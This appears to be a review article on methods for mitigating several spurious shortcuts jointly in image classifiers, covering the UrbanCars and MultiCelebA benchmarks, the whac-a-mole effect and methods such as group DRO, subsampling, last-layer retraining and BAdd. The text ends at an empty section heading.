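# Methods for mitigating several shortcuts jointly in image classifiers

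## Why must several shortcuts be treated together?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. It learns to do this from training images that people have labelled. Each label gives only the class and doesn't show which part of the picture it refers to. If nearly all the training pictures of cows contain grass, a network can do well by detecting grass, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach.

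Grass here is a *spurious attribute*, a property of the image that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. It becomes a *shortcut* once the classifier has learned to use it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) makes the same distinction and lists cases from practice, including networks that relied on hospital identifiers when diagnosing pneumonia. The distinction matters because anyone with labels can measure a correlation in the data, but finding out whether a classifier relies on it requires examining how the trained classifier behaves.

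Photographs seldom contain just one shortcut. The background, a nearby object, the texture and a watermark may each correlate with the class. Yet researchers designed and tested most early remedies on data with a single shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built data with two shortcuts and found that remedies for one often made the classifier more dependent on the other. The *whac-a-mole effect*, which they named after the fairground game, is an increase in reliance on one shortcut, compared with an uncorrected classifier, caused by mitigating another.

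### Standard training

The uncorrected classifier in these comparisons comes from empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or standard training for short. Given images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and a classifier $f_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$, standard training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is small when the classifier gives the right class a high probability. Every image counts the same, and nothing in the formula favours one route to the right answer over another.

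Steinmann and colleagues collect several explanations from the literature for why a network would rely on a shortcut when the object itself is also in the picture. Often the shortcut is easier to learn. It can also be the better predictor in the training data, if the features that matter are noisier than the spurious ones. Very large networks are especially prone to the problem because they can memorise the few images on which the shortcut fails instead of learning anything general from them.

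An image classifier can be divided into two parts. The *feature extractor* $\phi$ turns an image into a vector, and the *last layer*, a linear classifier, turns that vector into class scores: $f(x)=W\phi(x)+b$. A shortcut can arise in either part. The extractor may capture little besides the background, or it may capture the background and the object equally well while the last layer gives the background too much weight. Some repair methods assume that the problem is in the last layer and leave the extractor unchanged. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), a theoretical study of how networks learn such features, calls this assumption tenuous.

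### UrbanCars

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts of exactly known strength. Each image is a collage with a car in the middle, a scene behind it and a smaller object to its right. The task is to classify the cars as urban (such as sedans and hatchbacks) or country (trucks and vans). The scenes are also either urban (alleys and crosswalks) or country (forest roads and field roads), and so are the objects, with fireplugs and stop signs as urban and cows and horses as country. The car fits into a square half as wide as the image and the object into one a quarter as wide, so the background fills more than two thirds of the picture.

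The background matches the car's class in 95% of training images, and the object also matches it in 95%. An image is *bias-aligned* for a cue when the cue has its usual value for the image's class, and *bias-conflicting* when it does not. Two classes, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight *intersection groups*, each with one class label and one value of every spurious attribute. Within a class the two matches are independent, so their probabilities multiply. The table below gives the resulting counts for 4,000 training images per class, and its last column shows how a standard-trained classifier does on each kind of image.

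| Background | Object | Share of the class | Images per class | Accuracy after standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| usual | usual | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% | 3,610 | about 99.2% |
| uncommon | usual | 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% | 190 | 82.3% |
| usual | uncommon | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% | 190 | 86.4% |
| uncommon | uncommon | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% | 10 | 28.4% |

The car body alone points to the right answer in only ten of the 4,000 images. A classifier that got all ten wrong would lose a quarter of a percentage point of training accuracy, so standard training does little to correct those errors.

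### Gaps and worst-group accuracy

Li and colleagues first compute *in-distribution accuracy*, the average accuracy over the groups, weighted by their shares in the training set. They then compute three *gaps*, each the change from this accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both cues no longer agree with the label. The background gap uses images where only the background is uncommon, the object gap uses images where only the object is uncommon, and the joint gap uses images where both are. A gap near zero means that the cue hardly affects accuracy.

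Standard training reaches 97.6% accuracy in distribution, with a background gap of -15.3 points, an object gap of -11.2 and a joint gap of -69.2. (The accuracies in the table above are calculated from these figures, with 99.2% being the value that gives a weighted average of 97.6%.) The joint drop is more than two and a half times the sum of the two single drops, which is 26.5 points. It leaves accuracy at 28.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, so the shortcuts lead the classifier to the wrong answer most of the time.

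The extra loss of accuracy when both shortcuts are misleading makes sense if the classifier adds up evidence from the car, the background and the object, then picks the class with the higher total. If only one shortcut is misleading, the other still supports the correct class, which usually gets the higher total. If both are misleading, the evidence from the car usually can't outweigh two such strong cues. Testing one shortcut at a time will therefore badly understate the loss.

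Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a new standard classifier on UrbanCars and got 98.5% in-distribution accuracy, with gaps of -8.3 for the background, -10.1 for the object and -61.4 for both together. The large joint drop appears again, but in this run the object matters slightly more than the background, which reverses the earlier order. The results are therefore weak evidence of which shortcut is stronger under standard training.

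Most earlier benchmarks report a single figure, *worst-group accuracy*. For $K$ spurious attributes $a_1,\dots,a_K$, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) defines it as

$$\min_{(y,\,a_1,\dots,a_K)}\ \text{accuracy on the group with label } y \text{ and attributes } a_1,\dots,a_K .$$

Worst-group accuracy is a sensible measure if no group should be left behind, but it is poor at diagnosing which shortcut a classifier uses. Li and colleagues point out that the worst group tends to be one where both cues are uncommon. A classifier can fail there because it follows the background, the object, or both. The measure also depends on a single small group. In Alavi's run, accuracy was 20.0% on the worst group and 37.1% over both car classes on images with two uncommon cues.

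### How precise the figures are

The UrbanCars test set has only 500 images, which Li and colleagues spread evenly over the eight groups, leaving about 62 per group. An accuracy $p$ measured on $m$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$, which is 5.1 points for 80% on 62 images. The accuracy used to compute a gap pools the two car classes, so it is measured on about 125 images and has a standard error of roughly 3.6 points at the same level. Li and colleagues average over six training runs, which reduces the variation from training but not the error from sampling the test set, because every run uses the same test images. Comparisons between two methods are somewhat more reliable than these errors suggest, since both methods are evaluated on the same images.

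Sources disagree on the size of the UrbanCars test set. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) gives 1,000 images each for validation and test, which would shrink these errors by about 30%. However, *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 38.71%, 17.74% and 3.23% on the hardest UrbanCars groups, which correspond to 24, 11 and 2 images out of 62. A test set of 1,000 would have 125 images per group, and no whole number out of 125 gives 38.71%. Nine of the ten overall accuracies listed beside them also correspond to whole numbers of images out of 496, which is eight times 62. So 500 is almost certainly right for the test set in common use. Wang and Lu may have composed a larger one, because Li and colleagues released the code that makes the collages, not the finished images.

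### Mitigating one cue at a time

A *shortcut label* records the value of a spurious attribute in an image, for example "country background". Real datasets rarely have such labels for every attribute that matters. Li and colleagues simulated this by giving four established methods labels for only one attribute, to use in training and in choosing when to stop. Group DRO puts extra weight on whichever labelled group currently has the highest loss. Subsampling discards images until the labelled groups are equally large. Domain-independent training fits a separate classifier for each value of the labelled attribute. Last-layer retraining freezes the feature extractor and refits the last layer on balanced data.

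| Cue with labels | Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| background | standard training | 97.8 | -14.6 | -11.3 | -68.5 |
| background | group DRO | 96.0 | -4.2 | **-26.9** | -56.5 |
| background | domain-independent | 94.7 | +2.2 | **-27.0** | -25.2 |
| background | subsampling | 92.6 | +1.3 | **-36.4** | -35.8 |
| background | last-layer retraining | 97.4 | -9.8 | **-13.6** | -58.9 |
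| object | standard training | 97.6 | **-15.4** | -11.0 | -68.8 |
| object | group DRO | 95.7 | **-31.4** | -0.5 | -54.9 |
| object | domain-independent | 94.2 | **-36.1** | +2.8 | -35.8 |
| object | subsampling | 93.1 | **-60.2** | +2.5 | -62.4 |
| object | last-layer retraining | 97.4 | **-19.1** | -8.6 | -64.9 |

(The bold figures are the gaps for the cue without labels, apart from the -11.3 in the first row. Standard training differs slightly between the two halves because the labels at hand also decide at which point to stop it.)

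Every method shrinks the gap it has labels for and widens the other. Group DRO with background labels widens the object gap from -11.3 to -26.9, and subsampling on object labels widens the background gap from -15.4 to -60.2. Most of these changes are far too large to be test-set noise. The exception is last-layer retraining, whose side effects of 2.3 and 3.7 points could be chance, but its benefits are also modest. Li and colleagues find the effect both in their collages and in ImageNet's web photographs, where the cues are watermarks, textures and backgrounds.

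Worst-group accuracy alone would not have shown which shortcut each classifier in the table still relies on. All eight corrected classifiers beat standard training on images where both cues are uncommon, based on accuracies calculated from in-distribution accuracy and the joint gap. On these images, subsampling on background labels gets 56.8% and domain-independent training on object labels gets 58.4%, which is nearly the same. But subsampling has a background gap near zero and an object gap of -36.4, while domain-independent training has an object gap near zero and a background gap of -36.1. This difference would matter to someone choosing between them for a city with unusual street furniture.

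### Why the other cue still lowers the loss

Li and colleagues left a theory of the effect to later work, but counting images explains part of it. In each of the two classes, for example, subsampling on object labels keeps the 200 images with an uncommon object (5% of 4,000) and draws another 200 from the 3,800 with the usual object. This leaves 800 of the original 8,000 images. In this reduced set, a cow is as likely to appear beside a sedan as beside a truck, so the object no longer helps to predict the class.

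The background matched the class in 95% of images regardless of the object, and selecting images by object does not change that. On average, 190 of each 200 images still have the usual background, so a rule based only on the background classifies 760 of the 800 correctly. Standard training on the reduced set therefore still encourages the model to learn that rule. The other three methods do too, because none of them uses information about which images have a background that doesn't match their class.

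The unlabelled cue is right 95% of the time both before and after mitigation, and this unchanged accuracy does not explain why its gap should double or quadruple.

### Why its gap widens

In Alavi's analysis, the gap can widen even if the classifier gives the remaining cue no more weight. He uses a simple linear model in which the car body (the "core") indicates the correct class with probability $p$, each shortcut $j$ does so with probability $\rho_j$, and all of them are independent given the class. With unlimited data, logistic regression then gives each source a contribution equal to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the core and $\ln\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}$ for a shortcut. Each contribution is added when its source agrees with the label and subtracted when it does not. The classifier labels the image correctly if the total is positive.

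In UrbanCars, each shortcut matches the label in 95% of cases and so contributes $\ln 19\approx 2.94$. Suppose, for illustration, that the car body as the network perceives it indicates the right class in 88% of cases, and so contributes about 2. Suppose also that a method removes the background's contribution completely and changes nothing else.

| Images | Total with both shortcuts in use | Total once the background is neutral |
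|---|---|---|
| both cues usual | 2 + 2.94 + 2.94 = 7.88 | 2 + 2.94 = 4.94 |
| background uncommon | 2 - 2.94 + 2.94 = 2 | 2 + 2.94 = 4.94 |
| object uncommon | 2 + 2.94 - 2.94 = 2 | 2 - 2.94 = -0.94 |
| both uncommon | 2 - 2.94 - 2.94 = -3.88 | 2 - 2.94 = -0.94 |

Images with an uncommon object go from being classified correctly to incorrectly, although the object's weight stays at 2.94. This is because the background, which happened to agree with the label, no longer cancels the effect of the misleading object. Alavi calls this the loss of accidental support. In the example, it happens whenever the core contributes less than 2.94, meaning that the car body as perceived is a less reliable guide than either shortcut. The lowest total still rises, from -3.88 to -0.94, and Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy can never fall as a method covers more shortcuts. This agrees with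 the UrbanCars table, where a single gap widens in every corrected row while accuracy on the doubly uncommon images rises.

In this model, the classifier gets every group right exactly when the core feature contributes more than all the untreated shortcuts combined. A weak shortcut can therefore be left untreated without harm, so not every shortcut has to be found. In the example, the core feature contributes 2 and a single untreated shortcut contributes 2.94, so both shortcuts must be treated.

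The theory describes a linear model and may not fully carry over to deep networks. In Alavi's simulations of the linear model, the direction of the change in accuracy matched the theory in 99.4% of 19,200 combinations of group, shortcut and treated set, but this mainly checks the algebra. When he randomised the treated shortcut in only half of the training inputs, only 35% of the predicted losses appeared. He also reports changes in the predicted direction in deep networks, on both synthetic and real images.

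The published gaps allow a rough test of whether mitigating one shortcut amplifies another. If the cues' contributions add, and a method only removes the background's, then accuracy on images with an uncommon object should fall between the two values that standard training gives with the background for and against the right answer. In the upper half of the table, those values are 86.5% and 29.3%, and both Group DRO (69.1%) and subsampling (56.2%) fall well between them. In the lower half, the limits are 82.2% and 28.8%, and subsampling's 32.9% is just above the lower one. Most of the widening of the gaps therefore requires no extra weight on the other cue, so the gaps don't support the word "amplifies". Subsampling on object labels is the likeliest exception, but it also discards nine tenths of the training images. A network that has seen 800 cars instead of 8,000 has probably learned less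 about car bodies, so a background of unchanged weight does more harm.

Still, there are good reasons to think that weights can shift as well. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a mechanism that may explain how. During training, each image influences the weights in proportion to how badly the network still fits it. Under the usual logistic loss, an image whose total favours the right class by $m$ has an influence of $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is 0.5 at $m=0$ and about 0.02 at $m=4$. Once the network has learned one cue that settles most of the images, those images have little influence, and the network learns their other cues weakly or not at all. The paper demonstrates this with a small network trained on two-dimensional points. When a slight shift makes the two classes separable along the horizontal axis, the network ignores the vertical axis.

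On UrbanCars, a network under standard training starts to classify mainly by background. On this argument, the network gets little signal to learn from the co-occurring object while the background gives the right answer for 95% of the images. If the background became useless, the network would fit those images badly again, the signal would return, and the network could learn to use the object, which is also right 95% of the time. But it could also learn more from the car body, and the mechanism doesn't determine which of the two would gain more. If the car body did, mitigating one shortcut would help against the other. According to Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, it is still unclear how a network comes to capture some correlations and not others.

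Another possible explanation applies to methods that keep the feature extractor frozen and delete a cue from its output. Mertia and colleagues estimated the directions that represent background and object in the feature vectors of CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and captions. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 0 would mean no overlap. Deleting one direction leaves part of the other behind, and they suggest that the classifier then relies more on what remains. They consider this a likely reason but did not isolate it experimentally.

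Mitigating one shortcut may make a model give more weight to another, or it may only remove the support that the first cue provided. Accuracy gaps cannot distinguish these effects because they are based only on whether answers are right or wrong. Distinguishing them would require swapping a single cue in an otherwise identical image and measuring how much the class score changes, once under standard training and once after mitigation. UrbanCars is well suited to this test because its images are made of cut-out parts.

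## Can every combination of shortcuts be labelled and balanced?

The four methods that widened the gap for the unlabelled cue on UrbanCars can also use labels for both cues at once. When Li and colleagues tested them this way, no gap was wider than under standard training. Their results still differ greatly on images where both cues are uncommon.

| Method, with labels for both cues | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Accuracy, both cues uncommon |
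|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard training (no labels) | 97.6 | -15.3 | -11.2 | -69.2 | 28.4 |
| group DRO | 91.6 | -10.9 | -3.6 | -16.4 | 75.2 |
| domain-independent (DI) | 89.0 | -2.2 | -1.0 | +0.4 | 89.4 |
| subsampling (SUBG) | 71.1 | -4.7 | -0.3 | -6.3 | 64.8 |
| last-layer retraining (DFR) | 89.7 | -10.7 | -6.9 | -45.2 | 44.5 |

(The last column is the sum of in-distribution accuracy and the joint gap.)

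Much of the spread in the last column probably comes from how each method uses the 20 training images in which both cues mislead.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss of standard training with the loss of whichever group is currently worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write $L_g(\theta)$ for the average training loss on group $g$ and look for the weights that solve

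$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta).$$

A weighted average is largest when all its weight sits on the largest term, so the same problem can take the form $\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, where the group weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. Training alternates between two updates. The group weights move towards the groups with high loss, and then the network takes a step to reduce the newly weighted loss:

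$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g(\theta)}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h(\theta)}},\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta_\theta\sum_g q_g\nabla L_g(\theta).$$

In practice, the losses are computed on small batches of images. With the step size $\eta$ of 0.01 used in the UrbanCars runs, if one group's loss is one unit above another's, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by about 1% per update, and by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) over 100 such updates. The weights change gradually, so a single unrepresentative batch cannot dominate training.

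Group DRO has trouble with large networks, which can fit every training image. Once the loss is near zero in all groups, there is nothing left to rebalance. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and gender was the spurious attribute. Networks they trained to convergence correctly classified nearly all training images in every group, but only 41.1% of the test images in the worst group, with or without group DRO. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%, and stopping early raised it to 88.3%. Standard training with the same two measures reached 37.8% and 25.0%. Group DRO therefore needs something that prevents the network from memorising the small groups.

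CelebA's smallest group has 1,387 images, whereas the smallest in UrbanCars has ten. A network can memorise ten images early in training. Their loss then drops, and the update above reduces their weight, even if the network would still misclassify new images of the same kind. *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the weights on a face dataset with two spurious attributes and found this decline for the rarest groups. The same decline would also explain why group DRO still has a background gap of -10.9 on UrbanCars. Those runs used early stopping, but with the default weight penalty of 0.0001, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had needed 0.1 on CelebA and 1 on another dataset.

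### Group-balanced subsampling

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) defines subsampling as cutting every group at random to the size of the smallest before standard training. The number of images kept is therefore the number of groups times the size of the smallest:

$$8\times\min(3610,\ 190,\ 190,\ 10)=8\times 10=80.$$

The balanced subset contains 80 images, 1% of the 8,000 in the training set. Every pairing of background and object is equally common in both classes, so these two cues don't help to predict the class, either separately or together. But the network has to learn to tell sedans and hatchbacks apart from trucks and vans using only 40 images of each class.

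The joint gap of -6.3 is weak evidence of success because the classifier's in-distribution accuracy, measured when both cues have their usual values, is only 71.1%, compared with about 99% for standard training. A classifier can have a good gap and still be inaccurate, since one that guessed at random would have a gap of zero.

Subsampling has a much better record with a single spurious attribute. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared it with group DRO on two image and two text datasets. Subsampling averaged 78.8% worst-group accuracy against group DRO's 80.5%, and trained seven times faster. The researchers advise practitioners to try it first. In Waterbirds, one of the image datasets, bird photographs are pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the smallest group has 56 images. Subsampling therefore keeps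 224 of the 4,795 images, but worst-group accuracy still reaches 89.1%.

Their advice transfers poorly to UrbanCars, where the smallest group has 200 images when one cue is labelled but only ten when both are.

Upweighting multiplies each image's loss by a factor inversely proportional to the size of its group, which balances the groups without discarding any images. On UrbanCars, an image with two uncommon cues counts 361 times as much as one with two common cues. Kim and colleagues report that upweighting reached 93.4% accuracy in-distribution and 80.0% on images with two uncommon cues. Group DRO reached 91.6% and 75.2%, although the five-point difference on about 125 test images could be chance. The network can still memorise the heavily weighted images, and in an artificial example Idrissi and colleagues found that reweighting only worked well if they stopped training at the right moment.

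### Last-layer retraining

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is the version of last-layer retraining that Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) propose in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They fit the new layer by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero, and average ten fits on different balanced subsets.

The method depends on the extractor having captured the object as well as the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds. A standard classifier had 73.8% accuracy on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 93.7% when the same birds appeared on a plain grey background. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

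The choice of balanced images seems to matter a great deal, and may explain why the joint gap on UrbanCars is still -45.2. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend held-out images, which were not used to train the extractor. With these, worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 90.2% and 80.7% when they reused training images. The UrbanCars result comes from the version that reuses training images. It fits a layer with 2,048 inputs on the 80 balanced images that subsampling produces.

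Reusing the extractor's training images to train a new last layer is risky because the extractor may have memorised them. A memorised image's features can indicate the right class for reasons specific to that image, so the new layer learns little from them about the class in general. In another CelebA experiment, which supports this explanation, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the smallest group, blond men, from the extractor's training data but kept it in the balanced set for the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.7% to 89.0%, even though the extractor was trained on fewer images. A similar change made no difference on Waterbirds.

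The gap of -45.2 is therefore weak evidence that the extractor missed the car body. The UrbanCars validation set has about 62 images in each of the eight groups, or nearly 500 in total, none of which were used to train the extractor. Retraining on some of these would be a fairer test, though it would leave fewer for tuning.

### Domain-independent training

Domain-independent training keeps all 8,000 images and one feature extractor, but gives each combination of attribute values its own last layer, or *head*. UrbanCars has two background types and two object types, so there are four heads. Each head trains only on images with its own combination. The background type and object type are the same in all of those images, so neither can help separate urban cars from country cars.

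What does vary is how common the two classes are:

| Head | Urban cars | Country cars | Log-odds of urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| urban, urban | 3,610 | 10 | +5.9 |
| urban, country | 190 | 190 | 0 |
| country, urban | 190 | 190 | 0 |
| country, country | 10 | 3,610 | -5.9 |

The first head would do well by nearly always predicting "urban", and the last by nearly always predicting "country". If the classifier chose the head that fits each test image, these biases would bring the shortcuts back. The usual rule instead adds up the class scores of all four heads for every image. The biases of +5.9 and -5.9 then cancel, leaving mainly what the heads learned about the car. This rule also works without labels for the background or object of a test image. The biases cancel because UrbanCars is symmetrical between its classes, and some bias could remain with a less regular dataset.

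This method comes closest of the four to removing both shortcuts. Its joint gap of +0.4 is well within the test set's sampling error of about three points, and both single gaps are small. In-distribution accuracy falls from 97.6% to 89.0%. Some loss is expected, because both shortcuts give the right answer on 90% of in-distribution images. The corrected classifier would be worse for a user who only encounters images like those in the training set.

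### Groups defined by agreement

Kim and colleagues change both the groups and the rule for weighting them. They group images by whether each attribute has its usual value for the class, regardless of the class. UrbanCars then has four groups instead of eight, with 7,220, 380, 380 and 20 images. Every group contains both classes.

The background always indicates the right class in the group of 7,220 and the wrong class in the group of 20. An update that makes the network rely more on the background lowers the loss in some groups and raises it in others, while one that makes the network better at recognising car bodies can lower the loss in all four. Kim and colleagues therefore treat conflict between groups as a sign that the network is using a shortcut.

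To find weights that reduce the conflict, they borrow from multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with several goals that may compete. Let $w_1,\dots,w_N$ be the group weights, which are positive and sum to one. The network takes ordinary gradient steps on the weighted loss $\sum_i w_iL_i(\theta)$. At regular intervals (every ten steps on UrbanCars) the method also adjusts the weights to lower

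$$\sum_i w_i L_i(\theta)+\lambda\,\Big\lVert \sum_i w_i\nabla L_i(\theta)\Big\rVert^2,$$

with the network held fixed. The second term is zero when the weighted gradients cancel. At such a point no small change to the network can lower every group's loss at once, a condition known as *Pareto stationarity*. The factor $\lambda$ starts at zero and grows at each adjustment in proportion to the squared length, so the second term matters more as training goes on.

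If two groups have gradients of lengths 3 and 1 in opposite directions, the gradients cancel when the weights are ¼ and ¾, so the group with the smaller gradient gets three times the weight. The first term also shifts weight to groups with low loss, since this lowers the total. Both terms therefore have the opposite effect to group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss.

The method gives more weight to groups with low training loss because, in a small group, low training loss is a sign of memorisation. When Kim and colleagues gave all groups an equal share of the training, the network soon memorised the rarest group, which then had a low training loss and a high test loss. They describe the outcome of their method as a minimax solution, one that makes the largest group loss as small as possible, but their argument relies on the observed pattern of losses and is not a proof.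 If a rare group were hard to fit even in training, the method would tend to take weight away from it.

### MultiCelebA

UrbanCars consists of collages, so Kim and colleagues built a second benchmark, MultiCelebA, from real portraits in CelebA. The task is to recognise high cheekbones, as CelebA's annotators labelled them, and the spurious attributes are gender and age. Most training images with high cheekbones show young women, and most of the others show older men. To check that a network would learn to rely on these attributes, they trained one on images where all three properties coincide. Its predictions followed gender and age more closely than cheekbones.

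The table gives the accuracy on each kind of image, averaged over three training runs.

| Attributes | Training images | Standard training | Upweighting | Subsampling | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both usual | 60,802 | 98.2 | 79.0 | 77.1 | 81.2 | 91.3 | 82.4 |
| only age uncommon | 3,000 | 89.2 | 79.2 | 78.4 | 81.2 | 83.6 | 85.1 |
| only gender uncommon | 3,000 | 58.2 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 76.7 | 46.7 | 81.7 |
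| both uncommon | 150 | 19.0 | 78.7 | 78.0 | 74.6 | 28.5 | 82.6 |
| mean of the four | | 66.2 | 79.4 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 62.5 | 82.9 |

(The mean for standard training is calculated from the four rows above it. Kim and colleagues print 63.8, which does not match them.)

Their method beats group DRO by 8.0 points on the rarest images and by 4.5 on average. But upweighting and subsampling are stronger baselines than group DRO on the rarest images, even though subsampling keeps only 320 of the 66,952 training images. Because last-layer retraining did poorly, Kim and colleagues infer that the features from standard training are not good enough when there are several biases. But they too retrained the last layer on training images, so memorisation could explain the poor result here as well.

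Their ablations remove or replace one part of the method at a time to show where the gain comes from. With four equally weighted groups, the mean accuracy is 79.2%. Adjusting the weights by the first term alone lowers it to 77.3%, while the second term, the gradient term, raises it to 82.3% on its own. Using both gives 82.9%, so most of the gain comes from the gradient term. The gain also depends on the grouping, since the full weighting rule reaches only 79.2% on the eight conventional groups. Group DRO gains just 0.4 points from switching to the four new ones.

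Kim and colleagues also tested the trained classifiers with more attributes, adding first a slightly open mouth and then smiling. On images where all three attributes are uncommon, their method gets 70.0% and group DRO 61.4%. With four attributes, the figures fall to 43.1% and 29.6%. They present the three-attribute result as evidence that the method scales beyond two biases, but training used labels for gender and age only. The tests therefore measure how well a classifier debiased for two attributes handles others it was not debiased for. Smiling is a debatable choice, because a smile lifts the cheeks and may be part of what annotators saw as high cheekbones.

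On UrbanCars, Kim and colleagues' method reaches 91.8% in-distribution accuracy with a joint gap of -4.2, or 87.6% on the doubly uncommon images. The latter is 12.4 points above group DRO, but the comparison isn't quite even. The group DRO figures exactly match those of Li and colleagues, so they apparently come from the runs with the default weight penalty, whereas Kim and colleagues searched over penalties up to 1 for their own method. They also leave out domain-independent training, which gets 89.4% on doubly uncommon images, though with lower in-distribution accuracy. The test set has too few of these images to tell which of the two methods does better on them.

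The advantage over group DRO does not hold on every dataset. Each Multi-Color MNIST image shows a handwritten digit on a background whose left and right halves have colours that correlate with the digit. On images where both colours are uncommon for the digit, group DRO reaches 52.3% accuracy and the method of Kim and colleagues 48.1%, although their method has a slightly higher mean over the four groups (80.0% against 78.7%). Following earlier work, they tuned on this dataset's test set, so the absolute figures are probably optimistic.

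### The cost of the labels

UrbanCars needed no separate labelling because its makers chose every background and object. Li and colleagues could not test any of the label-based methods on ImageNet, which has no shortcut labels. Labelling its watermarks, textures and backgrounds would take nearly four million judgements, three for each of about 1.3 million training images.

Developers need labels on the validation images as well as the training images, so that they can choose settings and decide when to stop training. When Idrissi and colleagues made these choices using average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy across their four datasets fell by 14.9 points for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling, even though both methods still had training labels.

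Of these methods, last-layer retraining on held-out images requires the least labelling. It needs no shortcut labels on the training set, and on Waterbirds Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer with about 500 labelled images. But the held-out set must contain every combination, including the rarest. In photographs with the same cue frequencies as UrbanCars, one image in 400 has both uncommon cues, so someone would have to look through about 20,000 photographs to find 50 such images.

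## Can labels be used without handling each combination separately?

Each two-valued attribute doubles the number of intersection groups. Two classes and ten such attributes make 2,048 groups, but recording an image's attributes takes only ten judgements. Some methods therefore learn one component per attribute and add the components. This works if the attributes' effects on the label are additive, which is true of UrbanCars but not of every dataset.

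### BAdd

*BAdd* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) proposed the simplest form of the idea. During training, the method feeds the spurious attributes directly to the last layer, so the feature extractor does not need to learn them. After training, it removes this input.

For each attribute $j$, the method needs a vector $b_j$ of the same length as the image's feature vector $\phi(x)$. Developers can train a separate network to predict the attribute and use its features, or convert the attribute's label into a vector. The class scores during training are

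$$f(x)=W\big(\phi(x)+b_1+\dots+b_K\big)+c.$$

Afterwards they discard the $b_j$, freeze the extractor and refit the last layer on $\phi(x)$ alone. New images need no attribute labels.

The published version of *BAdd* (2025) describes a training cycle that the method is meant to break. A network that relies on a shortcut has almost no loss on bias-aligned images, so a batch with bias-conflicting images pushes it away from the shortcut. The loss on the many aligned images then rises sharply, and the next batches push the network back. The paper demonstrates this on digits with coloured backgrounds by inserting two conflicting batches every 200 steps. When the method supplies the attribute from outside, the loss on aligned images stays low, so later batches don't push the network back to the shortcut.

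Because the last layer is linear, each $b_j$ only adds a fixed amount to the class scores. Suppose that on UrbanCars these amounts have settled at each cue's log-odds, 2.94, and the extractor has learned nothing yet. An image whose amounts add up to favour the right class by $m$ then has an influence of $1/(1+e^m)$ on training, as in the earlier discussion of gradient starvation.

| Images | Number per class | $m$ from the supplied cues | Influence of each image | Influence of all of them |
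|---|---|---|---|---|
| both cues usual | 3,610 | +5.89 | 0.003 | 10 |
| only background uncommon | 190 | 0 | 0.5 | 95 |
| only object uncommon | 190 | 0 | 0.5 | 95 |
| both uncommon | 10 | -5.89 | 0.997 | 10 |

The images whose background indicates the correct class have a combined influence of 105, the same as those whose background indicates the wrong one. The extractor therefore gains nothing by learning the background. The same is true of the object, but learning the car body helps in every row. The ten rarest images supply only about 5% of the total influence, so BAdd depends on them far less than subsampling does.

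The calculation depends on the two cues being independent within each class, as they are in UrbanCars. Withdrawing the cues is also risky if developers refit the last layer on the original training images. The cues agree with the label in most of those images, so the new layer will use any trace of a cue that remains in $\phi(x)$.

*VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods on UrbanCars under one protocol, with five training runs each. Domain-independent training, which needs a head for every combination, reached 86.1% worst-group accuracy. BAdd, with half as many components, reached 84.6%. The worst-group accuracies are consistent with groups of 125 test images, as in the 1,000-image test set that Wang and Lu describe. If the groups are that size, the difference is about two images, so the two methods performed about equally well. *MAVias* (Sarridis,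 2025), a variant that supplies the bias information without shortcut labels, reached 80.8%.

Two other results in the comparison are reasons for caution. Group DRO reached only 20.0%, with a standard deviation of 14.2 points, although it had classified 75.2% of the doubly uncommon images correctly in the runs by Li and colleagues. The protocol evidently suits some methods badly. Bias Balance, which adds offsets based on known biases directly to the class scores, reached 66.2%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this to the method being designed for a single attribute. The result could also mean that BAdd's learned features do more than supply the offsets in the calculation above.

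### GMBM's fusion stage

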